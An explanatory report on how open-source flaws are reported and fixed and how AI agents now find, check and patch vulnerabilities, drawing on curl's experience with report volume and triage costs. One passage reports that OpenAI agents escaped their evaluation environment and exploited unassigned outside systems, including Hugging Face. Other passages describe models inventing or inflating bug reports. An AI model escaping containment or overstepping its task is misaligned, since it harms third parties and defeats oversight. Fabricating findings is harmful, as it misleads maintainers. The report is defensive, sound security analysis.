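# Open-source software, open-weight models and shared internet infrastructure under AI vulnerability discovery

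## How flaws in shared software are reported, recorded and fixed

Open-source software has source code, the text that programmers write and read, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The usual standard for such licences is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006). A licence that meets it must let people sell the software as part of a larger product, and must not exclude any group of people or any kind of use.

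Those terms let small pieces of code spread widely. A company that makes televisions, for example, needs its sets to fetch data over the internet. Its engineers could write that code themselves or use a free library, a ready-made component that other programs call on. A great many companies use libcurl, which the curl project publishes alongside a command-line tool for moving data across networks. curl's developers know of copies in phones, car entertainment systems, televisions, printers, home routers and best-selling games. Much of the web also depends on libcurl, because it became a default way to transfer data in PHP, a programming language used by roughly a quarter of all sites.

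Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, put the number of installations at around thirty billion in *a CVE dispute* (2026), on the blog daniel.haxx.se. The figure is a guess, because anyone may copy the library without telling the project, and the developers learn of its use only from licence notices, chance mentions and requests for help. In *curl installations per capita* (2021), on the same blog, Stenberg estimated that one household of four had between 59 and 74 copies. Few libraries are so widely installed, but nearly all commercial software contains some open-source code. The security company Black Duck found it in 98% of the 947 codebases it examined, as Data Centre Solutions reported in 2026.

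A maintainer reviews changes to a project, releases it and is responsible for it. By July 2026, 1,500 people had written code for curl, according to *1,500 curl authors* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg's slides, *the state of curl* (published under the handle bagder, 2026), show only fifteen maintainers and a core team of seven, who also form the security team. Two people, Stenberg and Viktor Szakats, committed 98% of the changes to the code in the preceding year. The project held $133,506 in May 2026, and Stenberg's salary comes from wolfSSL, a company that sells curl support.

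This project is well staffed by the standards of open source. Josh Bressers, writing for Open Source Security (2025), found that about 7 million of the 11.8 million projects in one catalogue had a single maintainer. The catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million, so around nine in ten projects with a known count had only one. About half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, also had one maintainer. In a 2024 survey of 437 maintainers by the company Tidelift, summarised by Socket, 60% were not paid for the work.

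### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave wrongly. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone breach a system's security. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international effort that gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier and a record, both of which people call a CVE. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) formally define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (by reading secret information), integrity (by making unauthorized changes) or availability (by stopping a system from running).

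Applying the definition takes judgement. curl's disclosure policy lists many problems that the team treats as ordinary bugs, including small memory leaks. Crashes that a malicious server can trigger usually count as ordinary bugs too, because such a server could already stall or flood the connection, and applications have to cope with that. The list also includes flaws that appear only when a programmer uses the library in ways that contradict its documentation.

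A mistake in a security check does not always receive a CVE, as a disputed case in curl shows. When curl opens a secure connection, it checks that the site's certificate, its proof of identity, covers the name the user asked for. A mistake in this check made curl accept a certificate it should have refused, but only for names that begin with a dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attacker would in practice need some access to the victim's own machine. The curl team fixed the mistake in December 2025 and declined to issue a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the American non-profit that settles such disputes, and in June 2026 MITRE sided with curl.

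Stenberg argued on daniel.haxx.se that every curl CVE sends security teams around the world to check their systems and install updates, work that the project itself never sees. The curl team can decide whether a flaw gets a CVE because curl is a CNA, an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers for its own products. Projects without that status ask MITRE, the authority of last resort, which also accepts requests from whoever found the flaw if the project refuses or does not answer.

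A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainer does not know about or that has no fix. An n-day is one whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere. A zero-day becomes an n-day when its fix comes out, and it can remain one for years on a device that nobody updates.

### From a report to an installed update

Traditionally, reporting a security flaw begins in private. Someone who suspects a flaw in curl, for example, files a report on HackerOne, a website for receiving such reports, where only the reporter and the security team can read it. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), on daniel.haxx.se, three or four reports were arriving each week, and a team member answered within an hour on average.

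The team then triages the report, deciding whether it is real, whether it describes a vulnerability and how serious it is. Several members usually take part, over hours or days. They question the reporter and run the reproducer, an input or small program that triggers the bug. Most reports are rejected at this stage. Some describe ordinary bugs, which the team moves to its public issue list, and a small fraction are confirmed as vulnerabilities.

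The curl team rates the severity of each confirmed vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical. It considers how hard the flaw is to reach, how common the necessary settings are and what an attacker would gain. It cannot consider how any particular customer uses the library, so a bank or a carmaker may rate the same flaw differently. The team also refuses to use CVSS, a common numerical scoring system, though other organisations later add CVSS scores to curl's records. In roughly the five years before September 2025, the team rated only two of about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities above medium.

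CVE-2026-92392, a high-severity flaw from autumn 2026, illustrates how the curl team rates severity. Stenberg explained the case in a post on daniel.haxx.se, which also carries *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an account of a code-scanning service. After an interrupted upload, curl could continue using memory it had already released, and a malicious server might exploit this to run its own code on the user's machine. Although that is among the worst possible consequences, the team rated the flaw high rather than critical because the attack needed an upload of roughly the right size, knowledge of the victim's system and a particular pattern of memory use, and a crash was more likely.

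curl's developers start writing a fix during triage, because a first patch tests whether they have understood the problem. For high and critical flaws, they work in a private copy of the code and merge the fix into the public version no more than 48 hours before release. They would prefer to keep it private until the release, but curl's automated tests run only on public code. Releases normally come every eight weeks, but the team may release early to fix a dangerous flaw.

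By March 2023, the curl team was putting fixes for less serious flaws straight into the public code without mentioning security, which gave the fixes weeks of testing before release. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly from the start. Stenberg attributed the change to a surge in reports, nearly all of them made with the help of AI.

While the fix awaits release, the team writes an advisory that explains the flaw and its possible effects, names the affected versions, identifies the exact changes that introduced and repaired the flaw, and credits the finder. The team also reserves a CVE identifier. On release day it ships the new version, announces the flaw on its mailing lists and sends the full record to the CVE database, where outside security tools retrieve it. It then makes the original report public, as it does with rejected reports.

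curl, the original or "upstream" project, has now done most of its work, but the distributions, products and users "downstream" that take its code are only starting theirs. A distribution is an operating system that bundles many open-source programs, such as Debian or Ubuntu. Its users often stay on an older version of curl for stability, so somebody has to backport the fix, which means applying it to that older version. For example, curl's record for CVE-2026-107928, a low-severity flaw from October 2026, lists repaired versions in four release lines: 8.14.3, 8.16.2, 8.20.2 and 8.23.0. The flaw entered the code in version 7.86.0.

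Makers of televisions, cars and routers have to build the repaired library into their own software and deliver the update to customers. The CVE rules discourage them from creating a new identifier for the same flaw. A product's advisory should cite the library's CVE, so that a customer with twenty affected products can see that they share a single cause. Each device stays vulnerable until a person or an automatic updater installs the new version.

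### What the embargo and the deadline are for

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after a fix is available or an agreed deadline has passed. The practice developed as a compromise between two older ones. Some finders told only the software's maker, which could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely if it faced no outside pressure. Others immediately published all the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993. This forced companies to act, but attackers got the details as early as users did, before any fix existed. The CVE Program does not require its members to adopt a coordinated disclosure policy, though it lists an embargo as a common element of such policies.

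An embargo is a period when the people who know about a flaw agree to keep it secret. This protects users by giving maintainers time to write a working fix before attackers learn of the flaw. It also lets distributors prepare updates together, so that one company's announcement does not expose another company's customers.

A fixed disclosure deadline limits the harm an embargo can do to users. Secrecy benefits a maker that would rather not spend money on a repair, and it leaves users unable to defend themselves by switching the product off or working around the flaw. The deadline also assures finders that they can eventually publish their work and take credit for it.

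How long a flaw should stay secret depends on which of these interests one gives more weight. Distributors debated this in 2012 on the oss-security mailing list. Marc Deslauriers objected that a week was a short time to prepare and test updates. Solar Designer (2012), in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*, replied that shorter embargoes bring users their fixes sooner and spare the quickest distributors from holding back finished updates. Shorter embargoes also leave less time for leaks and for rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw.

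The rules of the private list that distributors use today favour short embargoes. According to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, representatives of 24 systems receive advance warnings, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon's Linux and FreeBSD. An embargo may last at most 14 days, and less than seven is preferred. curl gives notice no more than seven days before a release. Recipients may share the information only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix, and may not deliver the fix to customers early. To join, a distribution must show that it normally ships fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because advance notice does little for users if their distribution is slow to ship the fix.

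Open development makes it hard to keep a flaw secret until the fix is released, because anyone can read a change in a public repository and work out what it corrects. In *Pre-notification dilemmas* (2023), on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg recounted how the distributors' list refused to keep six curl flaws secret because their fixes were already in the public code. He argued that a visible fix did not make the vulnerability public. Openwall's rules still treat a flaw as public once its fix is public, but they now include an exception for curl issues of low or medium severity.

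### The internet commons

curl rests on other shared things in turn. It relies on separate libraries for encryption, runs on operating-system kernels such as Linux (the kernel is the core program that controls the hardware), and follows protocols, the agreed rules by which machines exchange data. "The internet commons" is a name for this whole layer of resources that nearly everyone uses and no single user owns. It takes in common libraries, kernels and protocols, along with cryptographic standards, which specify how to encrypt data and prove identity. It also includes package registries such as npm, from which developers download components, and the vulnerability records themselves: the CVE list and the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which builds on it.

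How a flaw arises and gets fixed depends on where it is. A mistake in a library can be corrected once, in the upstream project, and the new version passed on to the software that uses it. A weakness in a protocol or cryptographic standard is in the design, so every independent implementation may need to change. Such a weakness can also appear without any change to the code. Under the CVE rules, an old algorithm can become a vulnerability because computers have become fast enough to break it. A failure in a registry or in vulnerability records can disrupt how people get fixes or learn that they need them.

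### Open-weight models and open-source software

"Open" means something different when it describes an AI model. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the model. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI* (Young, 2026) gives the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as examples.

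Weights are a poor substitute for source code because nobody can read them to find and correct a fault the way a programmer can with curl's code. People who want to change a model's behaviour usually train it further instead. The Open Source Initiative therefore distinguishes open weights from open-source AI. Developers of open-weight models typically withhold the training code and data, without which outsiders cannot reproduce the model or trace the source of a fault.

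Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a model counts as open source only if its developer releases the weights, the code that prepared the data, the training code and all the data that the law allows them to share. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists a few models that met these conditions in trials, including Pythia and OLMo, and several that did not, including Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

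Critics disagree about whether this definition is too loose or too strict. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called it terrible because it permits secret training data, which Schneier considers the real source code of a neural network. The Initiative answers that developers do not normally need the original training data to modify a finished model, and that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing the data. Some programmers think the definition demands too much, and would accept freely licensed weights together with the code for adjusting them.

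For security, the contrast with closed models matters more. People can use a closed model only through a company's service. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can monitor requests, refuse some, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, and that for the same reason nobody can act as gatekeeper. Anyone with a copy can train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall it.

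## How AI systems find and check vulnerabilities

Programmers used automated tools to look for flaws long before language models could read code. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on randomly generated inputs, varies the ones that reach new parts of the code, and records crashes. A crash is solid evidence that something is wrong, but a fuzzer tests only the code that its inputs reach. Static analysis examines code without running it, for example by tracing where data from an outsider could end up. It can cover a whole program, but it produces many warnings about situations that never occur.

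An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a compiler, debugger, fuzzer or static analyser, and that chooses each action based on the previous result. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) described using agents to search the Linux kernel, Apple's XNU kernel, Windows drivers, device firmware and web applications. Microsoft built a larger system, codenamed MDASH, from more than a hundred specialised agents that run on several models. Taesoo Kim, who leads the team behind it, explained the design in the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*.

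### From a codebase to a report

An agent first surveys where outside data comes in, how the components fit together, and which open-source libraries the software uses. It then selects which parts of the code and which types of flaw to examine, and it can choose badly. In one test, MDASH prioritized other code and missed a flaw in a parser, the component that interprets incoming text. Fuzzing usually requires someone to write harnesses, small programs that each feed inputs to one part of the code, and most projects have too few. Agents can write harnesses for a whole codebase.

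The agent next reads the selected code and proposes candidate findings, which are possible vulnerabilities that nobody has checked. A model can use what the programmer meant as well as what the code does. In XNU, for example, a programmer wrote in a comment that the program should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the line below tested for the opposite. Apple shipped the mistake in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. Bajaj and colleagues considered it trivial to spot by reading but much harder to reach by fuzzing, because a fuzzer would have had to vary the memory size and the incoming data together. Models also help find missing permission checks. These cause no crash, and a static analyser can find them only if someone has written a rule for that application.

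Kim's team gives each specialised agent one narrow type of flaw to look for, because a long list of instructions distracts a model. A general agent runs alongside them and catches more than half of all the bugs, though mostly shallow ones. Conventional program analysis still works out which functions call which others. It does this quickly and cheaply, whereas a model would have to read every line. Conventional tools also give repeatable results. Conference slides from GitHub describe AI findings as variable and recommend turning a newly found pattern into a fixed static-analysis query that can run across thousands of projects.

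Many false positives arise at this stage. Most of the candidate vulnerabilities that agents proposed for Windows drivers were wrong, often because a safety check was in a different function from the suspected one. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that AI tools raise far more false alarms on C and C++ than on languages such as Rust, which rule out whole classes of memory error. Bourzikas also said that models tend to give users the bugs they ask for, in reports full of speculation and qualifiers.

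Testing removes many of these errors. The agent builds the software and tries to write a reproducer, such as a PDF file that crashes a PDF viewer. A fuzzer finds such inputs through repeated random attempts, whereas an agent can work out what structure the input needs and revise it after each failure. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) points out that a working attack is hard to construct but easy to check, so an agent can keep trying until one succeeds. The same is true of reproducers, at least when the flaw causes a visible crash. This may be one reason why memory errors make up so much of what systems like FuzzingBrain have found. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* lists its finds in OpenLDAP, ImageMagick and Mongoose.

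Agents and fuzzers can do more together than either can alone. One Linux flaw survived from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing, because it appeared only when two distant pieces of code ran at almost the same moment. Fuzzers abandon paths that stop leading to new code, and they had no signal to continue with this one. An agent recognised that the two pieces were related and directed a fuzzer at them, which produced a crash. The agent then spent several hours, with many failed attempts, working out the cause and writing a reproducer. To trigger another flaw, more than a decade old, an agent wrote its own version of one side of a network protocol because existing versions were too inflexible.

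When software is impractical to run, as many Windows drivers are, an agent can use symbolic execution to calculate whether any input could reach a given line of code under the suspected conditions. This ruled out many suspected vulnerabilities. Checking firmware sometimes required physical equipment, and one agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, recommending brands and models. An agent had also reported blank encryption keys in a firmware image as a vulnerability, but when the researchers insisted on a test on the device, the Bluetooth traffic showed that the product never activated the relevant code.

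An attack can succeed in a test without exposing a real vulnerability. Agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and tested each one by running a reproducer against a local copy of the application. A second set of agents cut the list by half, and people reviewed the rest by hand. There were still many false positives. Some attacks worked only in the test environment. One needed credentials that only a trusted developer would have. In another case, the agent claimed that one user could obtain another user's data, but the application was designed to let both see it.

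Duplicates are an old problem, since a fuzzer can produce hundreds of crashes from a few bugs. MDASH merges overlapping findings straight after the scan. Agents then debate the remaining findings, a step with no counterpart in fuzzing or static analysis. One agent acts as the developer and defends the behaviour as intended, while another acts as an attacker and argues that it is worth fixing. If they fail to agree, the system marks the finding as doubtful and checks it more thoroughly. MDASH tries to build a reproducer only after this debate.

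This filter can discard real flaws. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* describes a case where the first agent correctly suspected that a program used memory after releasing it, but wrote only that this could happen if some cleanup code released the memory. The reviewing agents found no code path that did this and rejected the finding. A newer model, GPT-5.5, identified the exact line that released the memory, which gave the reviewers something definite to check.

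The last step is the report, which typically describes the bug, lists the affected lines and suggests a fix. A plausible fix would save the maintainer work compared with a fuzzer's output, which is only a crash. But a fix may block the reproducer without removing the cause, or it may break something else. Many finders do not attempt one. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), notes that the reports reaching the project rarely contain fixes.

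### From Big Sleep to the models of late 2026

In 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps in processes that people had designed, such as writing a harness. The first agents that could plan the whole task appeared later that year, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026), a survey based on a collection of more than 50,000 sources. One of these agents, Google's Big Sleep, found previously unknown flaws in real software in 2024. By the end of October 2026, its public tracker listed 87 reported flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 82.

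The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested systems that had to find and repair flaws. Early entries relied mainly on fuzzing and other traditional techniques, and models took on more of the work as they improved. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, so most of the scoring is weak evidence of how well the systems find naturally occurring flaws. But Bajaj and colleagues report that the seven finalists' systems also found 18 zero-days in that software. All seven teams published their code after the final in August 2025. Several members of the winning group, Team Atlanta, then joined Microsoft, where they built MDASH, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026).

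By mid-2025, some agents could work on a given target without help. In June, bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the XBOW agent to be genuine. In August, a system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention, and gave access only to selected partners. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. The survey gives this result particular weight because much of the code had already been through years of fuzzing and expert review. The system used a single model inside an agent framework, a simpler design than MDASH's panel of different models.

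At the highest level of the survey's scale, an agent selects its own targets and works across them for long periods. OpenAI's agents reached this level by accident in July 2026. During an evaluation, they left their test environment and, over days to weeks, found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in outside systems that nobody had assigned to them, including at the AI company Hugging Face. By November, agents that anyone could sign up for, and some running on open-weight models, were finding flaws unaided as precisely as an expert.

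### Finding, reproducing, judging and repairing

A system that finds flaws well may be poor at proving or repairing them, so Lbath and colleagues rate four tasks separately. They measure correctness as precision, the share of delivered results that hold up when the recipient or an independent reviewer checks them. "Expert" means right as often as a human expert, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published a precision rate for human experts. The dates below are for agents working on real software without human help.

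| Task | What counts as correct | Mostly right | Expert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover a flaw | The recipient or an independent check confirms a real vulnerability | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Validate a flaw | The agent confirms real candidates and rejects false ones | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Write a patch | The patch removes the cause without breaking the software | October 2025 | September 2026 |
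| Validate a patch | The agent accepts good patches and rejects bad ones, even if they pass the tests | October 2025 | September 2026 |

Precision does not measure how many flaws a system misses, and in real software nobody knows that number. An agent that reports ten easy bugs and overlooks a hundred hard ones can have perfect precision. Kim names two kinds of flaws that remain difficult: side channels, where a program leaks secrets through its timing or other physical behaviour, and departures from a formal specification.

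The gap between discovering and patching partly reflects missing evidence, since few developers publish how many of their patches hold up. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. The expert rating is based largely on OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for partners in which 0.53% of fixes were later rolled back. The rollback rate can understate failures because people roll back a fix when it breaks something, while a fix that only partly removes a vulnerability can go unnoticed and stay in place. An older study that the survey cites found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability.

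The survey's four tasks don't include judging severity, which maintainers have to do for every report. A reproducer isn't enough to determine severity, which depends largely on factors outside the code, such as how people configure the software. Stenberg calls AI "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context, and says the reports are polished but often wrong about security. Kim similarly distinguishes crashing a program from taking control of it, and the MDASH team is now trying to automate telling the two apart.

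### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known test is CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. A system receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. Microsoft's multi-agent system, MDASH, scored 88.45% at its launch in May 2026, ahead of 83.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. Microsoft later raised MDASH's score to 96.5% without changing the models, mainly by improving how the system maps a codebase before and during the scan. The later score includes any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the intended one.

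MDASH failed on the remaining 52 cases. It did not identify the flaw in 8 and wrongly dismissed it in 10. In the other 34 it could not build a working reproducer, often because the target accepted only complex files such as fonts or video, or because the software took too long to build. Microsoft then tried newer models on these 52 cases and solved between 19 and 23, depending on which model wrote the reproducer.

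CyberGym tests reproduction well but discovery only in part, because the system starts with a rough description of a known flaw. Some descriptions are vague enough that the system must still search for the flaw, but no task tests it on code without flaws, so the score does not include a false-alarm rate. The score also does not cover severity or repair. Microsoft acknowledges that real discovery involves ambiguity and incomplete information that a fixed benchmark does not capture.

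Another difficulty with known flaws is that they may appear in a model's training data. Microsoft announced a specialised security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, in November 2026 and tested it on CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark of vulnerability discovery. It excluded 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with the model's training data, according to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash*. On the other 813, the model scored 92.3% and a larger rival scored 91.5%. The difference is about seven tasks, and the models had different reasoning budgets, so it is weak evidence that either is better.

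### What a search costs

The price difference is much clearer. Microsoft reported that its model cost less than 2% as much per task as the larger rival. Its list price is $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with $10 for the rival. During the AI Cyber Challenge, Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model. As input, that many tokens would cost about $1 million at the rival's price and $10,000 at Microsoft's.

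These figures are computing costs, and Microsoft's comparison comes from its own offline tests. The cost of a confirmed flaw also depends on how many scans find nothing and how long people spend checking the results of the others. In late 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft ran a pilot that gives some idea of how much of the cost comes from human work.

### The MDASH pilot

In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All had received money from GitHub's fund for open-source security, so their maintainers were probably better prepared than most.

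The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how the reports were filtered. A Microsoft security model from the MAI Cyber family scanned first, and GitHub's Security Lab then removed duplicate reports. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab, which Kim leads, tested the remaining reports by hand, confirmed that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix. Maintainers received a report only after this work, privately and with the proposed fix.

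The manual checks took about two days per project, or about twelve days in total. If all seven researchers worked throughout, they spent 84 person-days of skilled labour, a little under one day per report. If they divided up the projects, the total was considerably lower. The system already included automated checking, but people still made the final checks.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in an official release. The share fixed is high for AI findings, but no comparison group received unchecked reports, so the pilot cannot show how much of the success came from the checking and how much from the choice of projects.

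The maintainers liked the format. One from ImageMagick said that it normally takes half an hour to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that reports with tested suggestions were much faster to handle. A Netty maintainer told the organisers that the bottleneck was now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, and that fixes depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

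## What the reports cost maintainers

Sending a vulnerability report takes little effort, and AI has reduced it further. Anyone with access to a model can point it at a project's code, wait a few hours and submit the output without checking or understanding it. Maintainers then have to triage the report, which includes working out who could trigger the fault and what that person would gain. They also have to read carefully, because dismissing a real flaw in a library with billions of copies would do far more harm than spending an afternoon on a false report.

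In slides from October 2026, Stenberg estimated that this work takes the curl team hours to days per issue. Higher-quality reports take longer, presumably because a reviewer must follow a detailed, mostly correct argument to the end to learn whether its conclusion holds. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

### From invented reports to accurate ones

In 2025 curl's main problem was invented reports. Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of that year's submissions were legitimate, as Axios reported in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), so the team read more than twenty reports for each legitimate one. Many were "AI slop", model output that nobody has checked. One report that Stenberg analyzed in the slides named a nonexistent function, described a crash that did not happen and quoted a made-up debugger session.

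curl had offered a bug bounty for six years and had paid out $86,000, according to RedMonk. It ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. The flow of reports then fell substantially, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), although the change of platform may explain part of the drop. GitHub suited the team badly. It emailed the full text of confidential reports, and it had no means of publishing rejected reports or labelling them as slop. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

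The reports soon returned in greater numbers, and this time they were mostly good. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) gives an average of more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg had counted three or four a week in September 2025, which is consistent with the doubling. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg, who normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, was spending nearly every day on the reports, and Stenberg's wife raised concerns about the hours for the first time.

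Reports reached curl's small team faster than it could comfortably handle them, and the growing list of unexamined security claims weighed on its members. The number of reports did not mean that curl's code had become worse. The first scan by Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a single low-severity problem, and Stenberg regarded each fix as an improvement.

The pace of reports rose again in the autumn. Stenberg's weekly note *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) describes a period of about ten new reports a day, which led the team to handle less serious flaws in public. Axios put the unbudgeted work at two to eight hours per report. At ten reports a day, that would mean 20 to 80 hours of work daily for a security team of seven, most of whom have other jobs on the project. The team cannot have spent that long on every report, since it dismissed some of them.

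### A month without reports

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. A notice on its HackerOne page asked visitors to come back in August. One person wrote to Stenberg's private address anyway, and Stenberg ignored the message.

*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and the older posts published with it report that the maintainers felt relieved within days of starting their break. Some travelled, and others went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation that they had neglected for months. Ordinary bug reports and proposed changes piled up a little, but the team later cleared them. Several other projects also took breaks.

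During the pause, curl still had to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours because it assigns its own CVE identifiers. Stenberg reckoned that the body above curl in the CVE hierarchy could assign an identifier in an emergency, but no emergency came. Companies with paid support contracts kept their support throughout. No new customers signed up for it, so Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may equally have been unaware of the pause, since many companies do not know which of their products contain curl.

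The maintainers benefited from a month's rest in July, and the pause caused no visible trouble. This does not prove that users were safe, because attackers who find an unreported flaw have good reason to keep it secret, and a break-in may go unnoticed for months. When the pause ended, Stenberg wrote that the team did not yet know whether it had given attackers an advantage, though it would be a surprise if it had.

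It is also unclear how much work the pause removed and how much it postponed. Stenberg expected a backlog of held-over reports in August, with more duplicates than usual. The next release, 8.22.0, fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl and its library, and the one after that, in October, fixed twenty-two. Held-over reports could have contributed to the increase, but so could better models and more people using them. People kept looking for flaws in July. Stenberg was also on the security teams of other projects that took no break, and reports to those projects hardly slowed.

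### Forty-five findings from OSS Scanner

In November 2026 the curl team reviewed a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning critical open-source projects. According to Stenberg's account on daniel.haxx.se, the team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, decided 3 were not bugs, and rejected 1 as wrong.

Of the scanner's 45 findings in this batch, only 5 (11%) were correct as reported, but 41 (91%) pointed to something the developers agreed was a defect. An invented report of the kind seen in 2025 would fail by both measures.

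A finding can describe the code correctly without identifying a vulnerability, as with the small memory leaks that curl's policy treats as ordinary bugs. To tell whether a bug is a vulnerability, somebody has to know how people use the library and what an attacker could already do without the bug.

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* gives an example from a private company's software. A model flagged a database query as a critical flaw because the program built it by inserting text into a command. Attackers are known to exploit this pattern to add their own commands. The query was worth checking, but it posed no risk because the inserted text was a fixed value in the source code that no outsider could change.

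Measured accuracy also depends on who judges the findings. curl's developers have reason to be strict, because each CVE they issue creates work for themselves and others. Finders have the opposite interest, because they get more credit for a vulnerability than for a bug. Outside assessors have less at stake either way but usually know the software less well. The independent firms that checked findings from Mythos Preview confirmed 90.6% of them, about eight times the share of OSS Scanner's findings that curl accepted as vulnerabilities. This gap is weak evidence about which system is better, because the two figures come from different code, the firms may have accepted flaws that curl would have filed as bugs, and curl had just fixed twenty-two vulnerabilities, which left fewer easy ones to find.

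Findings still need human review after AI models have checked them. Contrast asked Claude to review 523 findings that Claude itself had produced. Claude confirmed 1.1% of them and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voting separately, confirmed 14.9%. Contrast's engineers then reviewed the findings that had passed the vote and rejected half.

The batch was still worth having for curl. It contained five vulnerabilities, more than half the number that release 8.22.0 had fixed after 70 days of work, and 36 other real bugs. But the team had to judge nine findings for every vulnerability. At half an hour per finding, that takes about four and a half hours per vulnerability, not counting the time to write an advisory. At the upper end of Axios' range, it takes 72 hours.

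### The triage bill

In the October slides, Stenberg illustrated the imbalance between finding and judging with a calculation from the same Contrast article. Contrast used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan an enterprise application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high-severity. Contrast then assumed that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and needs 30 minutes to read a finding, trace the code and reach a decision:

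3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160

The scan cost about 9 cents per finding, and judging each finding cost about $36, roughly 400 times as much.

Contrast sells software that monitors applications while they run, and it ends the article by recommending that approach over scanning alone, so it has an interest in making AI scans look expensive. The 1,780 hours of labour is also an estimate; nobody spent that time going through the list. Contrast notes that it assumed every finding was worth examining, and that many are not. Different assumptions would change the result considerably.

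| Assumption | Hours of triage | Cost at $72 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 1,000 high-severity findings, 30 minutes each | 500 | $36,000 |
| All findings, 10 minutes each | 593 | $42,720 |
| All findings, 30 minutes each (Contrast's figure) | 1,780 | $128,160 |
| All findings, 2 hours each | 7,120 | $512,640 |
| All findings, 8 hours each | 28,480 | $2,050,560 |

The last two rows use Axios' range for reports sent to maintainers. These figures are too high for raw scanner output, much of which an experienced engineer could reject at a glance. Thirty minutes is reasonable for a properly written-up finding, and matches the low end of the time an ImageMagick maintainer told GitHub he or she needs to read and understand a report. Even the lowest cost in the table is more than a hundred times the cost of the scan. The broad conclusion therefore holds even if Contrast's assumptions are far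 off, at least for a simple scan with unfiltered results.

Contrast also tried a more careful scan, in which specialised agents traced data through the program, and this produced fewer but better findings. From a partial run, it estimated that scanning the whole application this way would cost between $43,000 and $107,000 in computing fees, and between $65,000 and $150,000 in total once engineers had checked the results. That total is about the same as for the cheap scan, but most of it would now go to computing fees rather than to checking.

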